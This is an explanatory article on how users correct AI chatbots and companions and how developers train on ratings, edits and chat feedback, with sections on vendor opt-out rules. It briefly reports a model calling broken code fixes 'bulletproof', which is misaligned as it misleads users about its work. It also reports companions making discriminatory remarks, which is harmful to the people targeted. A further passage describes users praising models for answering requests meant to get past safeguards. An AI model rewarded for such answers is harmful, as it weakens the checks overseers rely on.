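# User-driven value alignment: training language models on the edits, flags and ratings of their users

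## What user-driven value alignment is and how models learn from feedback

User-driven value alignment is the practice of users objecting to an AI system's output and trying to correct it to bring the system closer to their own values. Much of the research concerns AI companions, chatbots such as Character.AI and Replika that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character over weeks or months. When a companion makes a discriminatory remark, some users use the app's "rewrite" function to replace it with a line such as "I'm sorry, I know I was wrong". The conversation then continues as though the companion had apologised. One user who does this told interviewers that, given a good example, the companion gradually picks up the user's way of speaking and becomes more polite.

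The interviews come from Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025), who named the practice in *User-Driven Value Alignment*. They define it as a process in which users identify, challenge and correct outputs that they perceive as harmful in day-to-day use, hoping to bring the system into line with their values. They define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Under this definition of the practice, the user alone judges what is harmful, and an attempted correction counts even if it fails or wears off after an hour. The definition also appears to include corrections that push a chatbot towards a prejudice the user holds, although Fan and colleagues discuss malicious users as a risk of the practice.

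Fan and colleagues contrast user-driven alignment with alignment led by developers, in which the company's own staff choose the standard. That standard might be that a model should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", or it might be a written list of principles that the model uses to generate its own training comparisons. They object that users have little control over this process even when it includes their feedback, and that a single standard fits some communities badly. They also acknowledge its main advantage, which is that one accountable organisation applies safeguards consistently.

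Their other point of contrast is user-driven auditing, a term from *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022). In such an audit, ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in an algorithm and draw attention to it, but don't correct it themselves. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets non-technical users lead an audit, and a trial of it on Perspective API, a widely used program that scores the toxicity of text. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the lay auditors found the problems that technical experts already knew about and others that nobody had flagged. Fixing these problems was still up to the program's owner.

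In practice, auditing and correcting overlap. A user who gives a companion one star and types out the reason is doing something very like an audit. Fan and colleagues nevertheless count low ratings as a way of correcting a companion, because the user hopes the rating will change it. Whether the rating can do that depends on what happens to it afterwards.

### Correcting a conversation and retraining a model

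People use "correcting the AI" to mean two different things, and the difference is easier to see once you know what a language model does. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* that a language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it produces a reply by repeating this step. The predictions depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*.

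When a user rewrites a companion's reply, the edit changes the conversation given to the model, but not the model's weights. If the user replaces the reply with an apology, the model predicts its next reply from a conversation in which the companion has already apologised. Editing a character's description works in much the same way, because the app gives the model that description along with the conversation. The effect is immediate and private to that user. One person interviewed by Fan and colleagues had made a companion gentler through long, friendly conversation, but found that the same character still made discriminatory statements when they used a new account.

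Corrections of this kind may not last even within one conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of steering a model's values without retraining it, some using instructions in the prompt and others changing the model's internal activations. They ran multi-turn conversations with three models, in which the user and the assistant pushed towards the same value or opposing ones. When the values were opposed, the side that matched the assistant's original leaning often prevailed, and steering that seemed to work at first often faded or reversed after a few turns. A second model played the user, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people.

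The other kind of correction gives a company data it may later use to retrain the model. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user rates a ChatGPT reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the entire conversation can be used for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. This does not apply to business customers unless they opt in. Anthropic also stores the whole related conversation when a user clicks either thumb, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Any effect comes with a later version of the model and reaches everyone who uses that version. OpenAI does not promise to use any particular rating.

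Even the research conflates giving feedback with training a model on it. Fan and colleagues say a low rating leads the model to adjust its parameters, which is true only if the company trains on that rating.

### How a model learns from human judgements

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model learns language and a good deal of knowledge this way, but gains no particular tendency to answer questions well or avoid insulting people. Developers mostly use human judgements in a later stage called post-training.

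The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Someone writes or selects a good response to a prompt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that response more likely. A reply that a user has rewritten could serve as such an example.

Judging is usually easier than writing, so developers also collect preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. From many such pairs they train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption is that the gap between two scores determines how often people would prefer one response to the other:

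$$P(y_A \text{ preferred to } y_B) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a predicted even split. If $y_A$ leads by one point, the prediction is that people will choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

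The developers then let the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and shift the weights towards responses that score well. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the core objective as optimising a proxy reward for human preferences together with a penalty on distance. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

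The first term is the average score of the model's own responses. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that change is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an estimate from a limited set of judgements. Its scores are unreliable for text very different from what people judged, so a model trained on the score alone can drift into poorly written responses that score highly.

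Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It also keeps the trained model close to the starting model.

### Earlier work and what followed

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and it quickly began to post racist messages after users fed it abusive material. Fan and colleagues cite Tay as the standard warning about letting users shape a system directly.

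A more controlled line of work treated corrections as edits to text. *Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, used existing datasets in which each item held a situation, a response that violated some value and an acceptable response. An algorithm found the minimal sequence of insertions, deletions and replacements that turned the bad response into the good one. Liu and colleagues then trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to produce the edits followed by the corrected text. Because the corrected responses tended to be generic, they added reinforcement learning to make the responses fit the situation. One version of this step penalized drifting from the starting model, much as the formula above does.

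Human raters scored, from 1 to 7, how far each edited response improved on the original in its alignment with human values. The best version of the method averaged 4.85, 5.48 and 5.57 on three datasets. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions and nearly four times the size, averaged 4.20, 3.92 and 3.06. The comparison was uneven because the smaller model had trained on each dataset, while InstructGPT had only a prompt. The edits also came from an algorithm that reconstructed a path between two finished texts, not from users. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn from edits, but weak evidence of what real users' edits contain. In a smaller trial that came closer to testing this, hired annotators changed steps in the model's chain of edits, sometimes a single word, and the model completed the rest. On one dataset the results scored 5.28,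 against 4.56 for InstructGPT after annotators had reworded its prompt.

Later research studied people making their own corrections. Much of the team behind the companion interviews also built Minion, a browser extension that suggests replies when a user and an AI companion clash. In *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 public posts about such clashes, then had 22 users try the extension for a week. They argue that the platform should do some of this work, because a companion does not reliably respect the boundaries a user sets and nobody is accountable for its apologies.

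In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied language models used as research assistants rather than companions. They asked 12 researchers from different disciplines to keep a diary of moments when a model's response did not fit the situation, then ran four workshops on what the participants would like to be able to do about it. The answers included adjusting the model, understanding it better, and deliberately not engaging with it. Not engaging may be sensible for the user, but it gives a developer no correction to learn from.

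### Who gives the feedback, and what a local norm is

Three kinds of people judge a model's responses, and the training methods above will accept data from any of them.

End users ask questions for their own purposes. They know what they meant and what they will do with the answer, and they live with the result. Lam and colleagues point out that users also see effects of algorithms that technical auditors do not. Users usually respond when something bothers them enough, rather than in answer to a set question, and they use whatever button the app provides. They may also be wrong about the facts, and each of them sees only a small part of what the model does.

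Crowd workers are people paid by the task or the hour to judge outputs under someone else's instructions, without special training in the subject. Their stake in a response is the payment, and they will probably never see the response again. *Second Thoughts are Best* used 297 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each one dollar to answer 20 questions about human values. They took about five minutes on average, or roughly 15 seconds per question. For the best version of the method, each step towards the Republican end of a seven-point party scale was associated with a rating 0.16 lower, or nearly a full point from one end to the other. However, all the personal factors that Liu and colleagues measured together explained only 14% of the variation in ratings.

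Developers pay expert annotators, who have professional knowledge or training on detailed guidelines, to judge or rewrite responses. A pharmacist hired to correct answers about drug doses will catch errors that most users and crowd workers would miss, and her professional standing gives her a reason to take care. But unlike the user, she doesn't know who asked the question or why.

These differences matter most where communities disagree about what is proper. A local norm is a standard of conduct or speech that a community holds but outsiders may not share. Fan and colleagues give the example of comedians, whose expectations can conflict directly with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" standard. Comedy writers may consider a cruel joke about a politician good work, but a crowd worker who sees it out of context, under instructions to mark harmful text, has good reason to rate it poorly.

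Arzberger and colleagues object that the usual training method hides the disagreement by merging such judgements into a single signal. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer a mild joke to a cruel one, and the 30 who disagree are all comedians. Under the reward formula, the best-fitting model scores the mild joke about 0.85 points higher, because $\sigma(0.85)$ is roughly 0.7. The comedians' judgements reduce that lead but have no other effect on the score. When a comedian later asks the model for a joke, the mild one still scores higher, unless the prompt makes the setting clear and the training data included judgements from people who knew that setting.

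## What each feedback control records

Suppose a comedian asks a chatbot for a joke about the mayor's new parking scheme, gets "The scheme is so confusing that even the cars are lost," and finds it too mild. She can press thumbs down, report the reply, ask for another, delete it, rewrite it or type "meaner, please". Each action leaves the developer with a different record, and most of these records lack information needed for training.

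Call her prompt $x$ and the model's reply $y$. If she deletes the reply, the app can store at most $x$, $y$ and the fact that she deleted it. She may have found the joke too gentle or stale, wanted one about the fines that everyone in town is angry about, or hit the wrong button. The developer can't tell which, or what she would have preferred.

Now suppose she rewrites the reply as $y'$: "The mayor wants fewer cars in town, so he's fining people until they sell them." The developer has a joke that she accepts, but doesn't know what was wrong with the first one. The new joke is crueller and more specific, and it mentions the fines. A model trained on the two versions could learn any of these differences, and the record doesn't show which of them she cared about.

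The table sets out the most that each control can record. An app may keep less.

| Control | What the app can store | What the developer has to guess | Effort for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb or star rating | Prompt, response, a label or number | Which part of the response earned the rating, why, and what would have been better | One click |
| Emoji reaction | Prompt, response, the emoji | Whether the user liked the content, the tone or the end of the chat; what silence means | One click or long press |
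| Report form | Prompt, response, a ticked reason, sometimes a comment | What would have been better; whether the ticked reason was only the nearest one on offer | A few clicks, plus any typing |
| Regenerate | Prompt and two or more responses, in order | Whether the first response was bad or the user wanted variety; whether the last one was good | One click per attempt, plus reading |
| Rewind or delete | Prompt, response, the deletion | Why, and what would have been better; after a rewind, which of the lost messages was at fault | One or two clicks |
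| Rewrite | Prompt, response $y$, replacement $y'$ | The reason, and which of the changes mattered | Close reading and writing |
| Marked span | Prompt, response, the position of the liked or disliked text, often a reason | The replacement; whether unmarked text was acceptable | Close reading, highlighting and ticking boxes |
| In-chat complaint | The complaint, as the next message in the conversation | Whether the message is a complaint, and what it refers to | Typing a sentence |

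### What the controls capture

A rating usually comes without a reason. In the AI Assistant for Unity, a program for making games, clicking Good Response or Bad Response sends the rating immediately, and an optional comment box then appears, according to Unity's *Provide feedback*. Users who choose Bad Response can also follow a link to report an answer as offensive, inappropriate or harmful. A star rating carries more information than a thumbs up or down if people use the scale in the same way, but one user may give three stars to an answer that another would give five.

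Some forms also let users give a reason. Inworld's *Character Training*, a guide for people who build AI characters, describes a thumbs down that opens a list of reasons and a text field, both optional. The company decides which reasons to list. If they include rudeness and factual mistakes but not excessive politeness, the comedian has to tick a box that doesn't fit or type out her objection to explain her rating, and a count of the ticked boxes will understate complaints like hers.

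*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta records Love reactions, the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it. Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a 1 for a heart or a 0 for no heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the zeros include replies that annoyed people, replies they thought were good, and replies to people who had never discovered the gesture. The hearts are ambiguous too, because users often give them to end a conversation warmly.

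Users may regenerate a reply without being dissatisfied with it. Inworld lets them ask for a new response as many times as they like until one satisfies them, and suggests that they edit the reply by hand if none does. If a comedian regenerates a joke three times and then stops, a developer shouldn't assume that the fourth joke is better than the others when recording her preference. She may have run out of patience, or she may have wanted four jokes to choose from and used the second.

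Rewinding is even harder to interpret. The *Chat Menu Guide*, a help page for a character-chat app, lists a command for returning to an earlier point in the chat. A user who rewinds because of one remark may also lose a dozen messages she didn't object to.

Rewriting a response gives the developer the best evidence of what the user wanted, but it is also the most work for the user. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, say that direct editing is often mentally demanding and is hard to scale up. They instead asked paid annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked in long answers, tick reasons from a fixed list, and add a comment if they wished. The list came from a pilot in which three other annotators had explained their marks in their own words. Across 277 responses, the annotators marked an average of 4.7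 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per response.

The annotators took 455 seconds to mark up two responses and choose the better one, against 419 seconds to choose alone. Ordinary users would probably notice a bigger difference, because the annotators had to read two long answers closely in either case, whereas someone who presses thumbs down may have read only two lines. CH-Wang and colleagues leave to future work whether the person who asked the question could also mark passages, as a richer alternative to thumbs.

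The annotators in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues hardly ever agreed on exactly which passages to mark or why. The researchers attribute this to the task, which did not ask anyone to mark every good and bad point, and suggest that the annotators might well have endorsed one another's marks. If that is right, a developer should not assume that readers approved of the text they left unmarked.

Users can complain in the chat without a special control. The app stores a message such as "That is not what I asked" with the rest of the conversation. The message often includes a reason, but it has no label, so a person or a program has to work out that it is a complaint and which reply it concerns. The wording can be ambiguous. For example, "Great, another parking joke" could be praise or sarcasm. Han and colleagues list the sentiment of the user's next message among the signals a developer could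 use, along with whether the user continues the conversation and whether she returns the next day. Continuing and returning take no extra effort, and users may not realise that a developer can count them as feedback.

### Where the record goes

A correction can end up in the current conversation, a stored memory or character setting, a queue for human review, a training set, or more than one of these.

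A rewrite first changes the current conversation, as it did for the companion users who inserted an apology, so it helps the user even if nobody at the company sees it.

A stored memory carries a correction into later conversations with the same user. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the Memory setting controls how ChatGPT personalises its responses, and a separate setting controls whether OpenAI can train on the user's chats. The comedian could refuse training and still have ChatGPT store her taste for cruel jokes, or allow training and have it store nothing. If she objects to a joke in a temporary chat, OpenAI does not save a memory of her objection or train on it. If she later saves the chat, her usual settings apply. OpenAI does not say whether rating a reply in a temporary chat changes this.

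Character.AI's guide for people who create characters, the *Character Book*, lists "Character Training from conversations (e.g. star ratings)" as one of four influences on how a character responds. This could mean that ratings change the weights of a model, or that the app stores them with the character and uses them to steer its replies without changing the model.

A correction can record a human reviewer's judgment instead of the user's. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that specially trained teams review the feedback users submit about Gemini, Google's chatbot. Reviewers of Gemini chats judge whether responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. If the comedian gives the parking joke a thumbs down and a reviewer writes the replacement, $y'$ reflects the reviewer's idea of a good joke instead of hers, and the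 reviewer might well make the joke gentler.

Even a record that reaches a training set may be used to train a model other than the one the user talked to. Anthropic may use conversations under safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, as part of enforcing its usage policy. Those models could get better at detecting abuse without any change in how Claude responds to users.

Anthropic also removes the link between a rating and the user's ID before using it, and does not combine the rating with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but makes local norms harder to find. Twenty ratings from one comedian look much like ratings from twenty different people, so the company could not trace a consistent standard through them. It could still find clues in the conversations, which it stores along with any custom style or preferences.

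### Consent, opt-outs and storage

Ratings add little to the supply of ordinary chats. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of the privacy policies of six American developers, found that all six train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some do not. Finding the rules takes work because they can be spread across several policies, and OpenAI alone relied on at least six.

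Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had switched on a setting that allowed it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that from September 25, 2025, the company's terms allowed training unless the user switched the setting off.

Rating a reply can override a user's opt-out from training. OpenAI's exception covers the entire rated conversation, and Google's can also cover unrelated chats. Gemini users can turn off Keep Activity, the setting that lets Google save their chats and use them for training. If they then submit feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and any content from connected apps. It may use all of this to develop its machine-learning technologies.

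Wheeler describes a similar exception at Anthropic, which may still process content that users who have opted out report through its feedback tools. ConductAtlas' *Training Data Use and Opt-Out Carve-Outs* claims that the company does train on such content. Anthropic itself says it "may" use feedback for training, research and analysing its services.

What counts as feedback is less clear. OpenAI gives the thumbs buttons as an example, and its pages on training and data controls do not mention regenerating a reply, editing one or complaining in the chat. A user who has opted out of training and types "you got that wrong" has given feedback in the ordinary sense. The opt-out presumably still covers that chat because the user pressed no feedback button, but OpenAI does not say so explicitly. Anthropic describes its storage rule only in terms of its thumbs button. The question matters less for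 users who have not opted out, since either company may train on the whole chat anyway.

Even when users have switched training off, OpenAI may also train on their personal accounts' sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for more sensitive security work.

Business customers have the opposite default, but a rating can still lead to a conversation being shared. In the Playground, a page where developers try out OpenAI's models, the thumbs-down button appears only if the organisation has enabled feedback sharing. According to OpenAI, pressing it gives the user the option to send the conversation so far, including uploaded files. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?*, which covers commercial products, describes pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button as one way to let the company train on chats. An employee could therefore share a conversation that the employer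 wanted to keep private.

Companies can also keep feedback longer than the chat it came from. Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity. It disconnects them from the user's account. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes, but its pages on training and data controls give no period for feedback. Once a company has disconnected a rating from an account, it may be unable to find the rating if the user later wants to withdraw it.

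It is unclear how Character.AI treats ratings. The company trains its models on some user data and says it takes steps to remove personal information first, according to Martisiute's *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide* (2026). Only accounts in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area can opt out, and the opt-out covers only new content, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?* BAA Atlas describes this as a rule about chat content, so it is unclear whether a star rating or a report would override the opt-out. In June 2026 Character.AI removed a link labelled "About our Model Training" from the footer of its Safety Center, according to ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Safety Center* (2026). This removed one route to the company's own explanation, but it does not show that the company's practice changed.

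There is even less evidence about Replika. RoboRhythms, a blog, reports that Replika sends chats to outside model providers and bars them from training on the text. Even if true, this doesn't show what Replika itself does with ratings and edits. The blog also claims that Character.AI's terms provide no opt-out, which conflicts with BAA Atlas' account, so the blog is weak evidence on either company.

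### What users believe happens

In the OpenAI forum thread *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, o.auth asked whether the thumbs on a Pro account meant that OpenAI was training on the chats. Another user replied that the buttons stayed visible after they had switched training off, so users can't tell from the buttons' presence whether training is on. Pressing one, however, may allow OpenAI to train on the chat. The same user also complained that the help page did not clearly explain how OpenAI uses feedback from ChatGPT, though OpenAI's current pages do state the rule about rated conversations.

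ConductAtlas suggests that many people who think they have opted out may still be contributing data. This is plausible, because clicking thumbs up or down feels like sending a single vote rather than a whole conversation, but it is conjecture.

Users of character apps may make the opposite mistake and overestimate what an edit changes. The apps' wording encourages this. Caveduck, a character-chat app, advises users to edit a response that seems incorrect "to help train the AI", without specifying what the edit trains. Inworld groups ratings, regeneration and editing under character training. A user who rewrites several replies and finds the later ones better may reasonably conclude that the model has learned something, but the edited conversation would be enough to explain the improvement. Trying the same character from a new account is a better test. One person interviewed by Fan and colleagues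 did this and found that the old behaviour was still there.

Users' beliefs about how their feedback is used probably affect which corrections they make. Someone who thinks that a rewrite trains the model has a reason to write it carefully. But users who know that pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send a private conversation to the company have a reason to press neither. If many people reason that way, developers will receive fewer ratings on the conversations that users consider most sensitive.

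## What users correct and how they go about it

To learn what companion users object to, Fan and colleagues searched seven platforms (Reddit, TikTok, Xiaohongshu, Douban, Baidu Tieba, Weibo and Zhihu) for complaints about companions making discriminatory remarks. They kept 77 posts that described an incident clearly and had started a lot of discussion. They then contacted people who had posted such complaints and had tried to correct the companion, and interviewed 20 of them for one to two hours each.

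The interviewees had all talked to companions for more than six months, at least five hours a week. They first described what the companion had said and what they did about it. Then they went back to the same companion and tried to correct it while thinking aloud. Finally, they looked for a new discriminatory remark to correct, usually by picking a character likely to make one, such as a playboy or a male chauvinist.

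### Six kinds of prejudice

Fan and colleagues sorted the complaints into six kinds. Misogyny came up in 48 posts and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30. They give no counts for the other four, which were prejudice about appearance, disability, race and social class. Since the two counts add up to 78, at least one of the 77 posts must have fallen under both headings.

One woman asked a companion to listen to her, and it replied that it didn't have to because she was just a woman. A transgender user described getting wonderful replies that misgendered them. Another user, whose character walked with crutches, got into an argument with a companion that threw the crutches out of the window. One interviewee courted a companion that rejected them for being poor. When the interviewee wrote that, years later, they had become a billionaire, the companion declared its love.

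The counts don't measure how common each kind of prejudice is. The researchers chose the posts by hand for their detail and variety. Their search terms included misogyny, homophobia, ableism, racism and classism, so the categories partly reflect what they were looking for, though they also searched for complaints about religion, which is not among the six kinds. They suggest that misogyny had the highest count partly because women make most of the complaints about discrimination by companions.

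### Machine, baby or cosplayer

The interviewees explained the remarks in three ways, and most used more than one. All 20 sometimes described the companion as a baby that other users had taught bad habits. Seventeen described it as a machine and blamed the training data or the developers. Eleven described it as a cosplayer, someone dressed up as a fictional character, and attributed the prejudice to the role it was playing.

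Users who see the companion as playing a role may decide not to correct it. One interviewee, talking to a character from Chinese history who kept praising women's obedience, wasn't sure whether to teach an ancient man about gender equality. Another thought some prejudice suited a playboy character. A developer who sees only a sentence therefore can't tell whether it is a fault or fits the character.

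Fan and colleagues link each explanation to a way of correcting the companion, although they caution that the two do not always match. In their data, the two match almost perfectly. The 17 people who described the companion as a machine are the same 17 who used the app's rewind, regenerate, rewrite or rating controls, and all 20 people who described it as a baby also tried to persuade it to change. People's explanations may guide how they correct the companion, but the match is so close that the researchers may also have inferred some of the explanations from the corrections.

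### Seven ways to correct a companion

Counting the interviewees whom Fan and colleagues list under each strategy gives the following totals.

| Strategy | Interviewees | How well they thought it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rewind the chat, or regenerate or rewrite a reply | 11 | Often briefly; the remarks tended to return |
| Give a low rating | 9 | One rating may do little, but many might help |
| Reason with the companion | 11 | Can last if the user is patient |
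| Persuade it gently | 6 | Can last |
| Express anger | 7 | Sometimes works, but can leave the user exhausted |
| Change the character's settings | 8 | Fewer such remarks, though the earlier chat can still have an effect |
| Use role-play conventions | At least 4 | A quick apology, but the prejudice remains |

The role-play conventions come from online communities where people write stories together. A writer who wants to speak as themselves marks the comment "OOC", for "out of character". Two interviewees used such notes to ask the companion to stop making discriminatory remarks and then go back to the story. Another wrote a stage direction in which the companion looked confused but was beginning to realise its mistake.

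Every interviewee tried reasoning, gentle persuasion or anger, but only nine gave a low rating. A developer who collected only ratings would have missed more than half of these people, even though they were annoyed enough to complain in public.

Six interviewees had rewound a conversation, which deletes the later messages. That is a serious loss for someone who has been talking to the same companion for months. One interviewee asked whether you would make your boyfriend forget several months of memories because of something he said in anger. Another said that starting again with GPT-4 made little difference, but that erasing a companion's conversation would destroy an emotional bond they had worked hard to build. Both had still rewound at some point. A third knew that deleting the conversation would solve the problem but couldn't let go of the good memories. A user who leaves an offensive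 remark in place therefore doesn't necessarily accept it.

The effect of rewinding also tended to wear off. One interviewee said the companion would soon say something unpleasant again, and expected to give up on it one day. By contrast, an interviewee who had reasoned with a companion said the effect usually lasted a long time, though the teaching took patience, like raising a child.

Fan and colleagues compare this to the way children learn, but the way a model uses a conversation offers a simpler explanation. After a rewind, the model continues from much the same text that led to the remark, and that text contains no objection to it. After an argument, the model continues from text that includes the user's objections and perhaps the companion's agreement. This would also explain why one interviewee thought that old remarks could keep affecting a companion after its settings had changed.

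Two interviewees argued with a companion for hours without changing it and suffered for it, one describing mental and physical exhaustion. A third lost their temper and got the result they wanted, but still felt indignant. None of the three is among the seven people listed under anger, so the table's totals are probably minimums.

All these judgements about what worked come from the users themselves. Fan and colleagues did not measure whether any strategy changed a companion's behaviour, and their evidence covers only short-term effects. They also chose people who had complained and kept trying. Users who ignored the remark or deleted the app might well describe their options differently.

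### What researchers wrote in their diaries

The companion study is mostly about prejudice because its researchers were looking for it. Arzberger and colleagues, by contrast, gave 12 researchers diaries two weeks before the workshops to record any kind of unsuitable response. Participants wrote down what they had wanted, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended.

Most of the problems they describe are unexpected responses and failed tasks. Models invented authors and sources, misquoted texts and muddled the information in figures. One participant asked for help with code in the statistical programming language R, and ChatGPT called its fixes bulletproof although they didn't work. Another spent longer prompting the model for a drawing than it would have taken to draw it by hand.

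A few entries came closer to a clash of values. One participant asked broadly for publications on movements against slavery and got material mostly about the United States. Another asked how to handle distress among research participants, and the model suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis would conflict with the study's focus on lived experience. A small number of participants were satisfied with what they got.

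Participants mostly tried to fix a bad response by writing a more precise prompt. They added examples, named authors or told the model which terms to avoid, and one used what they called "a bit of angry wording". One participant started a new session so earlier prompts would stop affecting the results. The more technically experienced participants were more willing to keep trying, while one participant said they weren't interested in learning prompting tricks.

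Participants talked about values when facilitators asked them, in workshops of about three hours, to explain why each incident mattered and what was at stake. They named scientific integrity, reliability and intellectual humility, along with wider commitments such as sustainability and care for other people. An invented reference that appears in a diary as a factual error can be described in the workshop as a threat to the integrity of someone's research. Because the exercise was designed to bring out values, it can't show how often people have them in mind when they correct a model.

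Participants also sketched controls they wanted. One proposed buttons for marking a response as understood or misunderstood, and as valid or invalid. Another drew a world map showing where the model's material came from, with a compass for shifting the focus elsewhere. Either control would give developers some of the explanation that a thumbs down leaves out.

### How often people give feedback in a chat

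Interviews and diaries depend on what people remember or choose to write down. Chat logs don't have this problem, though someone has to decide which messages count as feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such messages into praise and four kinds of negative feedback:

- rephrasing the request
- saying that the response is wrong
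- saying that it is wrong and how to fix it
- asking for something the response left out.

They extracted more than 170,000 examples of feedback from conversations between people and models.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the same categories to label 109 conversations by hand, this time marking every message after the opening request. Seventy-five came from LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people compare models. The researchers later dropped one of these because of a labelling mistake. The other 34 came from WildChat, a collection from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for permission to publish their chats.

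In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Most of the feedback in later messages was negative, and praise was rare.

These numbers are too high to use as estimates for ordinary chats. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier set whose compilers had labelled examples of feedback, and a conversation that ends after one reply can't contain a follow-up message. The definition of negative feedback is also broad. It includes "Could you label the y-axis?" because the first response evidently left something out, but the user may have thought of the label only after seeing the chart.

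A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked for WildChat messages in which users doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant said, or insisted on their own position. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant clearly challenged a view they had stated, and 8.2% after it endorsed one. In a small random sample of challenges, the pushback rate was 8 to 10%. A language model did the labelling and the assistant's responses weren't assigned at random, so the comparison doesn't prove that being challenged caused the difference.

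Huang also used a model to classify whether the assistant's position was correct. Users pushed back after 19.3% of the assistant's challenges classified as correct and 23.8% of those classified as incorrect. If these classifications are roughly right, a user's objection is fairly strong evidence that the assistant disagreed with the user, but much weaker evidence that the assistant was wrong.

### What sets off complaints and praise

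Most negative feedback seems to follow unsuccessful attempts to help rather than refusals. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere.

Vague requests may explain some of the negative feedback from people who are trying out models. In LMSYS, requests that led to negative feedback scored 0.22 for specificity, against 0.31 for requests chosen at random. In WildChat the two scores were almost the same, so there is little sign of this among people using a model for everyday tasks.

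Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average, as measured by Perspective API, the scoring program from the audit by Lam and colleagues. When Liu and colleagues read the conversations, they found users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests that it might have refused. Some users were trying to get round the model's safeguards and praised it to encourage more such answers. A developer who treats all praise as a mark of quality would reward some of these answers.

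To study these triggers on a larger scale, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, pick out the feedback. In a test on their hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out weren't feedback. The comparisons may therefore reflect the complaints easiest for a model to recognise.

WildChat is also limited because its users are anonymous and, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), heavy users dominate it more than they do a random sample of chats from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

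Many dissatisfied users leave no correction that a developer could recognise in a log. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports interviews with 16 people about chatbot conversations that had gone wrong. One said the biggest problem was "context drift", in which the chatbot loses track of the conversation. The participants usually reacted to the latest response and gave just enough feedback to get the task moving again. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another model, fixed the text themselves or gave up. The inexperienced participants often gave up because they didn't know they could give feedback.

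### What people change in AI-written text

Much chatbot use is writing, where a follow-up message may not be a complaint. Someone who asks for a shorter second paragraph may have disliked the draft, or may always have planned to work in stages. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore and colleagues studied English writing sessions from WildChat and 21 million logs of Microsoft's consumer Copilot. They treat the model as a collaborator, and found that a few recurring behaviours explained most of the variation in what users did after their first request.

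Direct edits should show more clearly what people want. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), researchers asked people to edit AI-written text until it matched their own style. Participants cut dashes and words they associated with AI, such as "dive", and added contractions. They also made changes that would be hard for anyone else to predict, such as replacing "cozy" with "comfortable". They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. One participant changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call", a correction that only someone who knew about the call could have made.

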